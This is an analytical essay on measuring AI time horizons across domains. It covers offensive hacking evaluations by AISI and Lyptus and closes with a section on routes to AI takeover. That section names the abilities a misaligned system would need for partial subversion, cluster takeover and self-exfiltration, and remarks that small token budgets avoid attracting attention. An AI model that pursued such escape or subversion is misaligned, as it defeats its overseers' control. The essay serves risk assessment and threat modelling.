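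In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a general index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI still called GPT-6 Astra the best software engineering model to date, and it beat Claude Fable 5.1 on several of the coding benchmarks in OpenAI's own table. The choice of tests can therefore reverse a close ranking even within one domain. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a later comparison, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) similarly ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields of professional work but judged it bad at software engineering.

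These differences are small compared with the gap in computer use. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its scale, and those models came out about 14 months apart. At that pace, the three points between the two leaders in software are equal to about two months of progress. Computer use trailed by about two years in 2025.

Epoch AI scales each domain's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the indices can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software. They can still show whether one developer's models have become unusually strong in a domain, or whether a single model made a jump.

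### Why some domains move faster

The usual explanation for why mathematics and software lead is that their answers are easy to check. A developer can have an AI attempt a problem thousands of times, use a program to mark the results, and train the AI on the attempts that worked. Commercial interest also contributes to the lead, and *METR Time Horizons* notes that AI companies focus disproportionately on coding.

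Turning on-screen work into such exercises takes more effort. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, researchers had to build working copies of 31 web services, write the checkpoints, have two people carry out each task, and look for ways an AI could earn credit without doing the work. They tried generating tasks with a language model, but the results had unrealistic files and unrelated steps, and were easy to cheat on. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the final set. Training examples are also scarce, because companies seldom publish complete records of work that involves confidential data and in-house software.

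The rough horizons above suggest that computer use hasn't fallen further behind software since 2025, as we would expect if these costs were the deciding factor. Developers may have spent enough to overcome the costs, or skills learned on code and mathematics may carry over to work on a screen. GPT-5.5's tendency to write programs instead of clicking would fit the second explanation, but we can't tell the two apart from the published scores. The scores do support part of the tooling explanation, since finding the right button has become much less of an obstacle. But this progress exposed weaknesses in memory and checking that better tools for clicking won't fix.

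For driving and robotics, the likely obstacle is the need for physical trials. Even measuring progress takes a lot of driving. With METR's formula, a 50% horizon of 100 hours means one disengagement every 144 hours on average, so observing ten of them takes about 1,440 hours, or 43,000 miles at 30 miles an hour. A large carmaker with a thousand cars on the road could cover that in an hour and a half. The harder constraint is that a car can't learn by failing thousands of times in traffic, as an AI can with a program or a proof, and a simulator helps only as far as it matches the road. Most robot makers also lack a fleet. With ten machines, the same 1,440 hours would take six days of continuous operation, and any change to the software could mean starting again.

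## Whether an hour in one domain can be compared with an hour in another

Comparing horizons across domains assumes that the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI, and does so in the same way in every domain. If a proof that takes a person an hour is much harder for an AI system than one that takes five minutes, but a question about an hour-long video is no harder than one about a five-minute clip, then human time predicts difficulty in mathematics but hardly at all in video. Evaluators can test the assumption, and it fails in some domains.

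### What the slope reveals

The slope of the fitted curve, β, shows how strongly human time predicts success. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies an AI system's odds of failure by e^β. That is a factor of 1.82 for METR's usual slope of 0.6, but only 1.28 for a slope of 0.25. For a system with a 50% horizon of one hour, the curve predicts:

| Slope | Success on 4-minute tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 80% horizon |
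|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% | 23 minutes |
| 0.6 | 91% | 8% | 12 minutes |
| 0.25 | 73% | 27% | 77 seconds |

The horizon separates tasks the system can usually do from tasks it usually can't only when the slope is steep. If the slope is shallow, the line is nearly flat where it crosses 50%, so a small change in the score can shift the horizon a lot. METR's 2025 study of nine benchmarks therefore left a benchmark out of the main comparison if more than half of the AI systems had slopes below 0.25.

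Competitive programming passes this test easily, since the slope on LiveCodeBench was much steeper than 0.6. METR suspects that the hard puzzles there are harder in ways other than taking longer. The slope was also about the same for weak and strong systems, and this was also true of METR's own suite and Mock AIME.

A model's success at answering questions about videos falls only slowly as the videos get longer, so video length is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This could be because most of a long video is irrelevant to the question, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions with the relevant clips marked. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by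 about 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect at all. METR attributes this to questions about long videos taking about as many steps to answer as questions about short ones.

METR also found no significant relationship between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded at it on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance coding jobs. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own software tasks.

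Neither result is direct evidence against measuring tasks by human time, since a viewer can skip through a video and a client's price reflects more than hours. But both show that a plausible substitute for human time can be useless. This is a particular problem in robotics, where METR had only the length of demonstrations as a measure. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time itself may not be the best measure for robots.

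The science questions in GPQA Diamond are a more troubling case because their times came from experts. The time humans took on a question seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. As the benchmark saturated, the best systems did hardly worse on long questions than on short ones. Some of their remaining errors may come from faulty answer keys, a possibility METR listed to check. The pattern is uncertain because the sample is small and the range of times is narrow. If it is real, time horizons are not very informative on saturated benchmarks, and the strongest systems have usually saturated the benchmarks they are tested on.

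A narrow range of task lengths can also hide a real link between human time and success. In December 2025 the pseudonymous writer shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that the straight-line relationship in METR's own suite held only for tasks under a minute. A commenter reran the analysis without those tasks. Human time then explained 51% of the variation in success rates, down from 83%, but the slope hardly changed. Success fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of human time, compared with 7.2 in the full suite. One of the people who built the suite replied that they would expect a weaker correlation. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation, because it wouldn't vary. The slope is therefore better evidence than the correlation of whether the relationship holds for longer tasks, and it supports METR's side.

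### A nearly flat slope in office work

The largest test outside software gave a much shallower slope. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations, all of which a language model could help with in writing. People with experience of the job rated answers from 41 models on a scale of 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. Overall, 60% of the answers scored at least 7.

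A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by only 0.27. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so β is about 0.08, a third of METR's cutoff. On a curve that flat, a system with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 58% of four-minute tasks and 42% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be a few hundredths of a second.

Part of this flatness may come from measurement error, because the workers reported the task times themselves and random errors in those times would flatten the measured slope. But the slopes differed between kinds of work. In about half of the job families, success fell by a statistically significant amount as tasks got longer, at rates that differed almost threefold. In the others, Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. They conclude that the relationship between task length and AI performance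 can't be carried over from one part of the labor market to another.

The slope also affects how fast a horizon appears to grow. On the fitted curve, a horizon doubles each time the log-odds of success on a fixed task rise by β, so:

doubling time in years = β / (yearly rise in log-odds)

The same improvement in success therefore produces a shorter doubling time where the slope is shallow. Mertens and colleagues report that horizons in office work doubled every 2.7 months, compared with the four months METR found for software. Yet the failure rate on those office tasks halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. By the formula, the odds of success on a given office task rose about 1.4-fold a year, while a four-month doubling time and a slope of 0.6 imply a sixfold yearly rise in software.

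For the same reason, a horizon threshold is informative only where the slope is reasonably steep. In software, systems go from mostly failing at tasks of a given length to mostly succeeding within a year or two as their horizon passes that length. With a slope of 0.08, no particular task length marks when systems gain the ability.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Even where human time predicts difficulty well overall, doubling it may not add the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis found difficulty nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. They distinguish predictiveness, which is how well human time predicts difficulty, from comparability, which is whether each doubling adds the same difficulty.

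The method estimates how hard each task is for AI based on which systems solved it. It assigns each system an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the gap between the two determines the chance of success. It then relates difficulty to human time with a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line. It also allows tasks from the same family to share some extra difficulty, so that 20 similar tasks don't count as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

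To check that the bend wasn't an accident of the data, they fitted the curve on four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest, rotating which fifth they held out. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight line's on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those systems' new horizons fell outside METR's original error bars. In a March research note, METR (2026) had thought it relatively unlikely that separating AI difficulty from human time would have such a large effect.

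Despite this result, METR's chart seems to track software ability well, though its scale in hours is doubtful. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability numbers without converting them into hours, they could rescale them to match METR's published horizons almost exactly. They also warn that the curve could bend again for tasks longer than those available, which take people up to 30 hours. The working-week horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is already beyond that range.

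Gregory Lewis, a researcher who joined the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* and later expanded his argument, argues more generally that no available measure of AI capability has equal steps. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. But exam marks only show who is probably better, not by how much, so nobody would say that a student with six marks out of ten is 50% better at mathematics than one with four.

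Time horizons do not clearly avoid the problem. Hours have a true zero, and two hours are twice one hour, but the hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people rather than how capable the system is. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, a system whose ability improved at a steady rate would have a horizon that doubled at regular intervals, and the exponential trend would come from how human completion time increases with difficulty.

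Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of METR's original suite, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. Converted into time horizons, these scores make Claude Opus 4.5 twice as capable as GPT-5 and three times as capable as o3, and he doubts that we would say this of three engineers with the same scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, more than six hours longer than that of Claude Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to hours, that one update would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* adds that time horizons do little to describe differences between people, and gives the example of Isaac Newton, whose productivity is hard to express as a time horizon.

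A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, largely agreed with Lewis about what produces the exponential trend. The suite's tasks are spread roughly evenly across doublings of length, and raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate, so any reasonable curve fitted to the data gives an exponential trend. Whether this makes hours the wrong unit remains in dispute.

Time horizons don't have to be proportional to ability if the question is which tasks a system can do. Skilled work is paid by the hour, and a system that can do a week's work is useful, or dangerous, in ways that a system limited to an hour's work is not, whether or not its ability is 40 times greater. A threshold needs only an ordered scale, because stretching or squeezing the axis would move the system's horizon and the threshold together, and the system would cross on the same date.

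Lewis's objection is stronger against forecasts, which do depend on the choice of axis. A trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, so extending a straight line on each scale gives different dates. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible growth curves to METR's data and finds that they match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. The objection also applies to comparisons between domains. If human hours rise with difficulty at a different rate in mathematics than in computer use, ten doublings in one may not be as much progress as ten in the other.

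### Where one domain ends and another begins

These comparisons assume that we know which tasks belong in the same domain. Booking a flight on a website takes a person the same few minutes however an AI system would do it. But an AI system may receive the page as an image and have to click in the right place, or it may receive the page's underlying code and pick a button from a list. *OSWorld* mainly tests work from images, while *WebArena* lets systems use the code, but METR counted both as computer use.

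The two versions belong to one domain if we group tasks by the work they accomplish, but may belong to two if we group them by the skills they need. Both versions take a human the same time, so we can't use human time to choose between the groupings. In 2025 the choice made little difference, because horizons were very short with either kind of input. It matters more now that systems choose their own method. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, for example, GPT-5.5 often wrote code instead of clicking.

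Whether to group the methods together depends on the purpose. A test of whether an AI system could move money through a bank's website should allow every method the system would really have, since the bank's loss is the same whichever one it uses. Forecasts of progress should separate the methods, because the ability to read a screen and the ability to write a script may improve at different rates.

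Pooling tasks on which a system has very different horizons produces a horizon that describes none of them. For example, a system might have a horizon of 100 minutes on one half of a test and two minutes on the other, with a slope of 0.6 on both. If each half has the same spread of task lengths, the pooled 50% horizon is about 14 minutes. At that length, the system succeeds at 84% of tasks from the first half and 16% from the second. The pooled 80% horizon is about 12 times shorter than the 50% one, instead of the usual five, so the pooled curve is shallower than the curve for either half. A shallow slope can therefore be a sign that a "domain" is really two. Pooling can't fully explain the shallow slopes for office work, though, because Mertens and colleagues also found them within single job families.

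METR's headline suite has a version of this problem. METR first estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes, although the model had succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The estimate was that low because the model failed every task lasting two to four hours. According to shash42, there were only six of those, and most came from hacking contests, at a time when AI companies were wary of training models to hack. The low estimate may therefore partly reflect weakness at hacking rather than difficulty with longer tasks.

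Splitting domains more finely would reduce such mixing but leave fewer tasks in each. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading systems' horizons fell for most of 2025. Dividing those 14 among software, machine learning and security would leave too few in each to estimate a useful horizon.

### Which comparisons survive

The order of domains is the safest comparison, provided that human time predicts difficulty in each and the gap is large. It holds even when the shape of the curve changes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and also tried a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar length. The paper still describes its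 horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on whom the researchers chose as the human standard.

Horizons in two domains can be roughly compared if the gap between them is larger than the likely timing errors. In the November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, a systematic timing error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If two domains had errors of that size in opposite directions, the ratio between their horizons would be off by a factor of about 5.3 (2.3 × 2.3). A measured 50-fold gap could then be anything from ninefold to 265-fold, so the lag in computer use would still be large, though its exact size is uncertain. A measured threefold gap could disappear or reverse.

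Errors can be larger where nobody timed the tasks. Korenblit, a data science student who built a similar model of timing errors, reports that only about 60% of METR's estimated times fall within a factor of three of measured ones. The 80% horizon is also a poor basis for comparison. Moss estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. METR (2026) notes in a January list of the measure's limitations that doing better on very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve uses one slope for both short and long tasks.

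Growth rates are the most reliable comparison within a domain, but they can easily mislead between domains. METR's doubling time barely changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the trend. An error that grows with task length would change the trend, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose those people finished the harder tasks in half the time that the people timed on one-minute tasks would have needed. A rise in the horizon from one minute to 17 hours, which looks like ten doublings, would then really be 11, and the true doubling time would be 9% shorter than the measured one.

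Changing the definition of a time horizon has a far bigger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which an AI system is still more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Differences in slope can even reverse the ranking of which domain is improving faster. The time horizon doubled every 2.7 months in office work and every 20 months for Tesla's driving software, so office work was improving about seven times as fast by that measure. But driving was improving faster when measured by how quickly the failure rate halved. A doubling of the driving horizon means half as many disengagements per hour, so the software's failure rate on a short trip also halved about every 20 months, while the failure rate in office work took 26 to 34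 months to halve.

Comparing an hour of computer use with an hour of software work seems fairer. METR had to assume a slope of 0.6 for *OSWorld*. As a rough check, fitting the curve to GPT-5.5's results by task length on *OSWORLD 2.0*, with the typical task times used earlier, also gives a slope of about 0.6. But GPT-5.5 completed only 15 of the 108 tasks, so any slope between about 0.1 and 1.1 would be consistent with the data.

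## Hacking: a dangerous ability with its own measured horizon

Two groups have measured hacking with METR's method, in hours of expert time, so it is easier than computer use to compare with software. It also matters more directly for misalignment risk, because in most accounts of a takeover, an AI system breaks into computers at some stage. Researchers have run some of the same models through complete simulated attacks too, so we can see whether models with long horizons on separate tasks also do well in a longer operation.

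### The AI Security Institute's series

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on what it calls a narrow suite of hacking tasks. In each task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, explains how the institute turns the results into horizons. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

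AISI reports 80% horizons and allows a model only 2.5 million tokens per task, and both choices shorten its horizons. Under these rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI keeps the token cap to compare models of different ages, and because the newest models succeed so often without it that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. That estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Two models from the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then had horizons well above the trend.

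It's unclear how far above, because both models solved nearly every task in the suite. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, but the May results came from a newer and stronger version.

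### How the token budget changes a horizon

GPT-5.5 didn't always solve the sixth long task under the token cap, but it solved it on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. A model that runs out of tokens close to a solution scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress. Long tasks usually take more tokens, so the cap lowers success rates most on the long tasks that determine a strong model's horizon.

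Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, has measured this effect in a study of hacking horizons. Ten security professionals calibrated the time estimates for 291 tasks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 452*). The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds to about three hours, doubling every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months since 2024.

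In Lyptus's main results, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task. Lyptus also reported a horizon of 10.5 hours with ten million tokens. Both are 50% horizons, so reliability doesn't explain the difference. Using five times as many tokens lengthened the horizon 3.4-fold, or by 1.8 doublings, which is equivalent to ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured.

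Some of that gain may not come from the larger token budget. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus got the 10.5 hours by rerunning only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so the model got a second attempt at those tasks as well as more tokens. If attempts were independent and the slope were 0.6, a second attempt at the same budget would lengthen the 50% horizon 2.8-fold. The real effect is probably much smaller, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as GPT-5 did on METR's suite. According to the summary, the longest tasks were also just under seven hours long, so the 10.5-hour figure is an extrapolation.

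Reliability changes the horizon even more than the budget did here. If the slope for hacking is close to METR's usual 0.6, the figures for GPT-5.3 Codex would be:

| Tokens per task | 50% horizon (Lyptus) | 80% horizon (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.1 hours | 38 minutes |
| 10 million | 10.5 hours | 2.1 hours |

The largest of these horizons is 17 times the smallest, even though the model and tasks are the same. That difference is nearly as large as some gaps between domains, so comparing two domains means little unless the budgets and success rates match.

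Better evidence on token budgets comes from AISI's "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges and tracked their progress as they used more tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens let models complete a similar number of additional steps, with no sign of leveling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Recent models gained the most from extra tokens, so a fixed cap understates their ability the most and probably makes growth look slower than it is.

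An AI system could realistically use more tokens than either cap allows. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. At that price, AISI's 2.5 million tokens would cost about $2, while the human expert whose time is used to measure the task's length might work on it for a day. A misaligned system with even a little money or computing power could use far more tokens. The small budget is more realistic for a system still running on its developer's computers, where a large amount of unexplained work might attract attention.

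### Hacking and software at the same reliability

On growth, the two domains are close. AISI calculated a doubling time from METR's own 80% horizons so that it could compare like with like:

| Reliability | Hacking | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 (AISI) | 4.2 months since late 2024 (AISI, from METR's results) |
| 50% | 5.7 months since 2024 (Lyptus) | 4.3 months since 2023 (METR) |

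At these rates, the ratio of the software horizon to the hacking horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.2 a year using the first row and 1.6 using the second. The ratio of the software horizon to the driving horizon may have grown 14-fold in 16 months. Both hacking estimates leave out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and including them could erase or reverse the difference in growth rates between software and hacking.

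Much of the gap between the hacking and software horizons may come from the smaller budget used in the hacking tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours for hacking in Lyptus's study and about 12 hours for software in METR's. If the larger budget had helped Opus 4.6 as much as it helped GPT-5.3 Codex, its hacking horizon would have been close to 11 hours, well inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for software.

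By the spring, the time horizon in hacking may even have been longer than the one in software. METR estimated an early version of Mythos Preview's 50% horizon in software at 16 hours or more. METR's 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter than its 50% ones, so 16 hours corresponds to roughly three or four hours at 80%. On AISI's suite, the later version never failed a task of eight hours or more, which suggests an 80% horizon of at least eight hours in hacking. The versions differ and both suites were nearly saturated, so these results don't establish that hacking is the stronger domain. But hacking shows no sign of lagging behind software as computer use does.

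An earlier study appeared to show hacking lagging behind the headline horizon. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) found a 50% horizon of only six minutes in mid-2025, when the headline horizon was over an hour and a half. At the five-month doubling time he measured, the hacking horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus, which Peters later helped found, instead measured about three hours.

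Most of that tenfold discrepancy probably comes from the measurement. Peters ran each model once per task and relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate human times. He also based many of his estimates on the fastest team in a hacking contest, which he acknowledged could explain much of the gap with METR. The fastest team may finish in a fraction of the time a typical expert would need, so these estimates can make tasks look too short. His doubling time of five months was still close to both later estimates, which fits ErnestScribbler's finding that timing errors affect a horizon's level far more than its growth.

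The results for hacking and software are similar partly because much of hacking consists of reading and writing code, and because METR's suite includes some security tasks. AISI describes software engineering as a related but broader set of skills.

### From timed tasks to whole networks

In early 2026, models with horizons of several hours still failed to carry out full attacks in tests. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company with weak defenses. With a budget of 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average, up from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024. The best single run by any of the seven models tested reached 22 steps. GPT-5.3 Codex, the model with the 10.5-hour horizon, finished none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a similar test from the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* attributes this to weaknesses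 in long-range planning and in adapting to the situation, though the model did well on narrow, well-defined problems.

The gap closed within months. In AISI's May results, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. On CyScenarioBench, Anthropic reported scores of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.

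Less capable models have since completed The Last Ones too. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3 in August 2026, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so its developer cannot monitor every copy or withdraw the model. But the range has no penalty for setting off alarms, so a one-in-ten success rate would be much less useful to an attacker in a guarded network.

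The newest measurement uses a much harder range called Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months building. It simulates the network of a fictional research company, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it had nearly completed The Last Ones. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

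GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. The 15.4 hours are the model's own working time, not a horizon. Even if someone had timed skilled people on the attack, a single network that a model always defeats would give only a lower bound on its horizon. The token count is more informative. It is 29 times AISI's cap for the narrow suite, so we could learn little about an attack of this kind from a horizon measured under that cap.

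One model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and the next succeeded in every run it finished. The speed of this change matters for judging thresholds because, if a route to takeover depends on hacking, evaluators may get little warning between the first model that sometimes succeeds and one that almost always does.

### Real systems and defenders

Zero Energy was still easier to hack than a well-guarded company in some ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limitations AISI gave. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. One standard protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organizations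 rely on. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. These limit what ordinary users can do, though a misaligned system might ignore them.

Other limitations suggest that the results understate what the models can do. Real networks contain forgotten machines and careless users, and AISI thought better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the test network's design, took the results seriously enough to call for action in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI said the results supported OpenAI's judgment that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

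Evidence from real software is more mixed, and most of it concerns Mythos. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two abilities an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and turning a known flaw into a working attack.

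On the second ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If hacking horizons double every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead means a horizon nearly three times as long. According to the review, some people saw no difference between the two models because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or used benchmarks on which both scored near the maximum.

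The advance in finding flaws is harder to establish. Across 21 major organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the increase may reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in the code of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview may match an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

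A horizon measured on a fixed set of tasks doesn't account for the work defenders have already done on a real target such as curl. Each task in a hacking suite contains a flaw that someone has already found, whereas a real program that many people and tools have checked may have few flaws left. The more of this work defenders have done, the less the same skill achieves.

Real attacks so far have also had people directing them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, as Peters recounts. Models at the time had horizons of at most a few hours, but the people running the campaign could divide a long operation into short pieces. A misaligned system acting alone would have to divide the operation itself, so the results on whole networks are closer to its situation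 than attacks that people led.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (June 2026) describes hacking challenges that people without security expertise can now solve with AI agents. In 2025, novices could not solve them even with a chatbot and eight hours. But defenders have AI too, and RAND adds that tests of attack alone omit whatever AI contributes to defense. If defenders keep repairing a target with the same models, the hacking horizon needed to attack it successfully could rise over time. For targets that nobody repairs, it could stay the same, and intruders can choose to attack those.

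## Which abilities takeover and disempowerment would require

An AI system that breaks into a guarded network would still need much more to control a society. What it would need depends on the route, and published accounts describe at least four. AI systems could take over AI research and improve until people can no longer control them. A system could escape from its developer's computers and survive outside. It could also stay where its developer put it and gain power through institutions, persuasion and force. Finally, people could gradually hand over the economy, culture and state to AI systems without any system attempting a coup.

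These accounts are mostly scenarios and arguments, so they are better at showing which abilities would be enough than which are essential. An ability is essential to a route only if nothing else could replace it. For example, a system with money could pay people to move equipment, so it wouldn't need robots.

### Automated AI research

One route to takeover or disempowerment starts with work AI companies already give their models, such as writing code and running experiments. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months. If methods for controlling AI systems didn't improve as quickly, people could come to rely on systems they couldn't check.

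The essential abilities are software engineering and machine learning research, which METR's headline suite tests directly. The developer supplies the computers and wants the work done, so the AI doesn't have to hack anything or persuade anyone. It doesn't need robots either. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automating the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Automated research mainly faces the first kind of limit, because most of it can happen inside data centers.

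The headline horizon doesn't cover a researcher's whole job, though, because real research is probably messier than any task METR rated. A system could be good at carrying out a week-long experiment but bad at choosing which one to run. People could make those choices, but research would then speed up less.

Losing control of AI systems this way isn't yet a takeover, but the research could produce the abilities that other routes need. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) depends on this link, which Dean (2025), one of its co-authors, quantifies in *Security Forecast*. In the forecast, AI doubles the speed of AI research by December 2026 and multiplies it by 1,000 a year later. Dean assumed that hacking ability would rise with research speed, so the hacking horizon grows from 400 hours in August 2027 to 200,000 in December. That is nine doublings in four months,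 whereas AISI measured one doubling every 4.7 months.

Developers already assess this risk separately. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, and METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report. Claude Opus 4.6 had a software horizon of about 12 hours, and the headline horizon has more than tripled since.

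### Escape and survival outside

Dean is unusually specific about escape and states its thresholds as horizons. Dean distinguishes three outcomes:

| Outcome | What the AI achieves |
|---|---|
| Partial subversion | It runs unmonitored work on its developer's computers, and people don't notice or can't regain control without shutting the machines down |
| Full subversion | It controls a whole cluster, including the power switches, so people would have to intervene physically |
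| Self-exfiltration | It copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay |

The thresholds come from a poll of ten participants at an AI security session in January 2025. They considered an AI doing research in a data center that could withstand routine hacking by state agencies. According to the poll, the AI would need a time horizon of 271 days to take control of its own server and 303 days to exfiltrate itself.

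These figures aren't directly comparable with the hacking horizons that AISI and Lyptus measured, because Dean defines the hacking horizon by how long a task takes a team of five top professionals. Dean treats both poll results as roughly 3,000 hours, which for five people is 15,000 hours of work, or more than seven years of full-time work for one person. A system with a 40-hour horizon on the single-expert scale would need eight or nine doublings to reach that. The conversion is rough, since 271 days could mean about 2,200 hours at eight hours a day or 6,500 around the clock.

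This threshold may be too high for today's data centers. Dean expected the leading American company to have weaker security in December 2026 than the poll assumed, with defenses against criminal groups and insiders but not yet against routine state operations. Experts can also overestimate how long a network will withstand an attack, as AISI did with Zero Energy.

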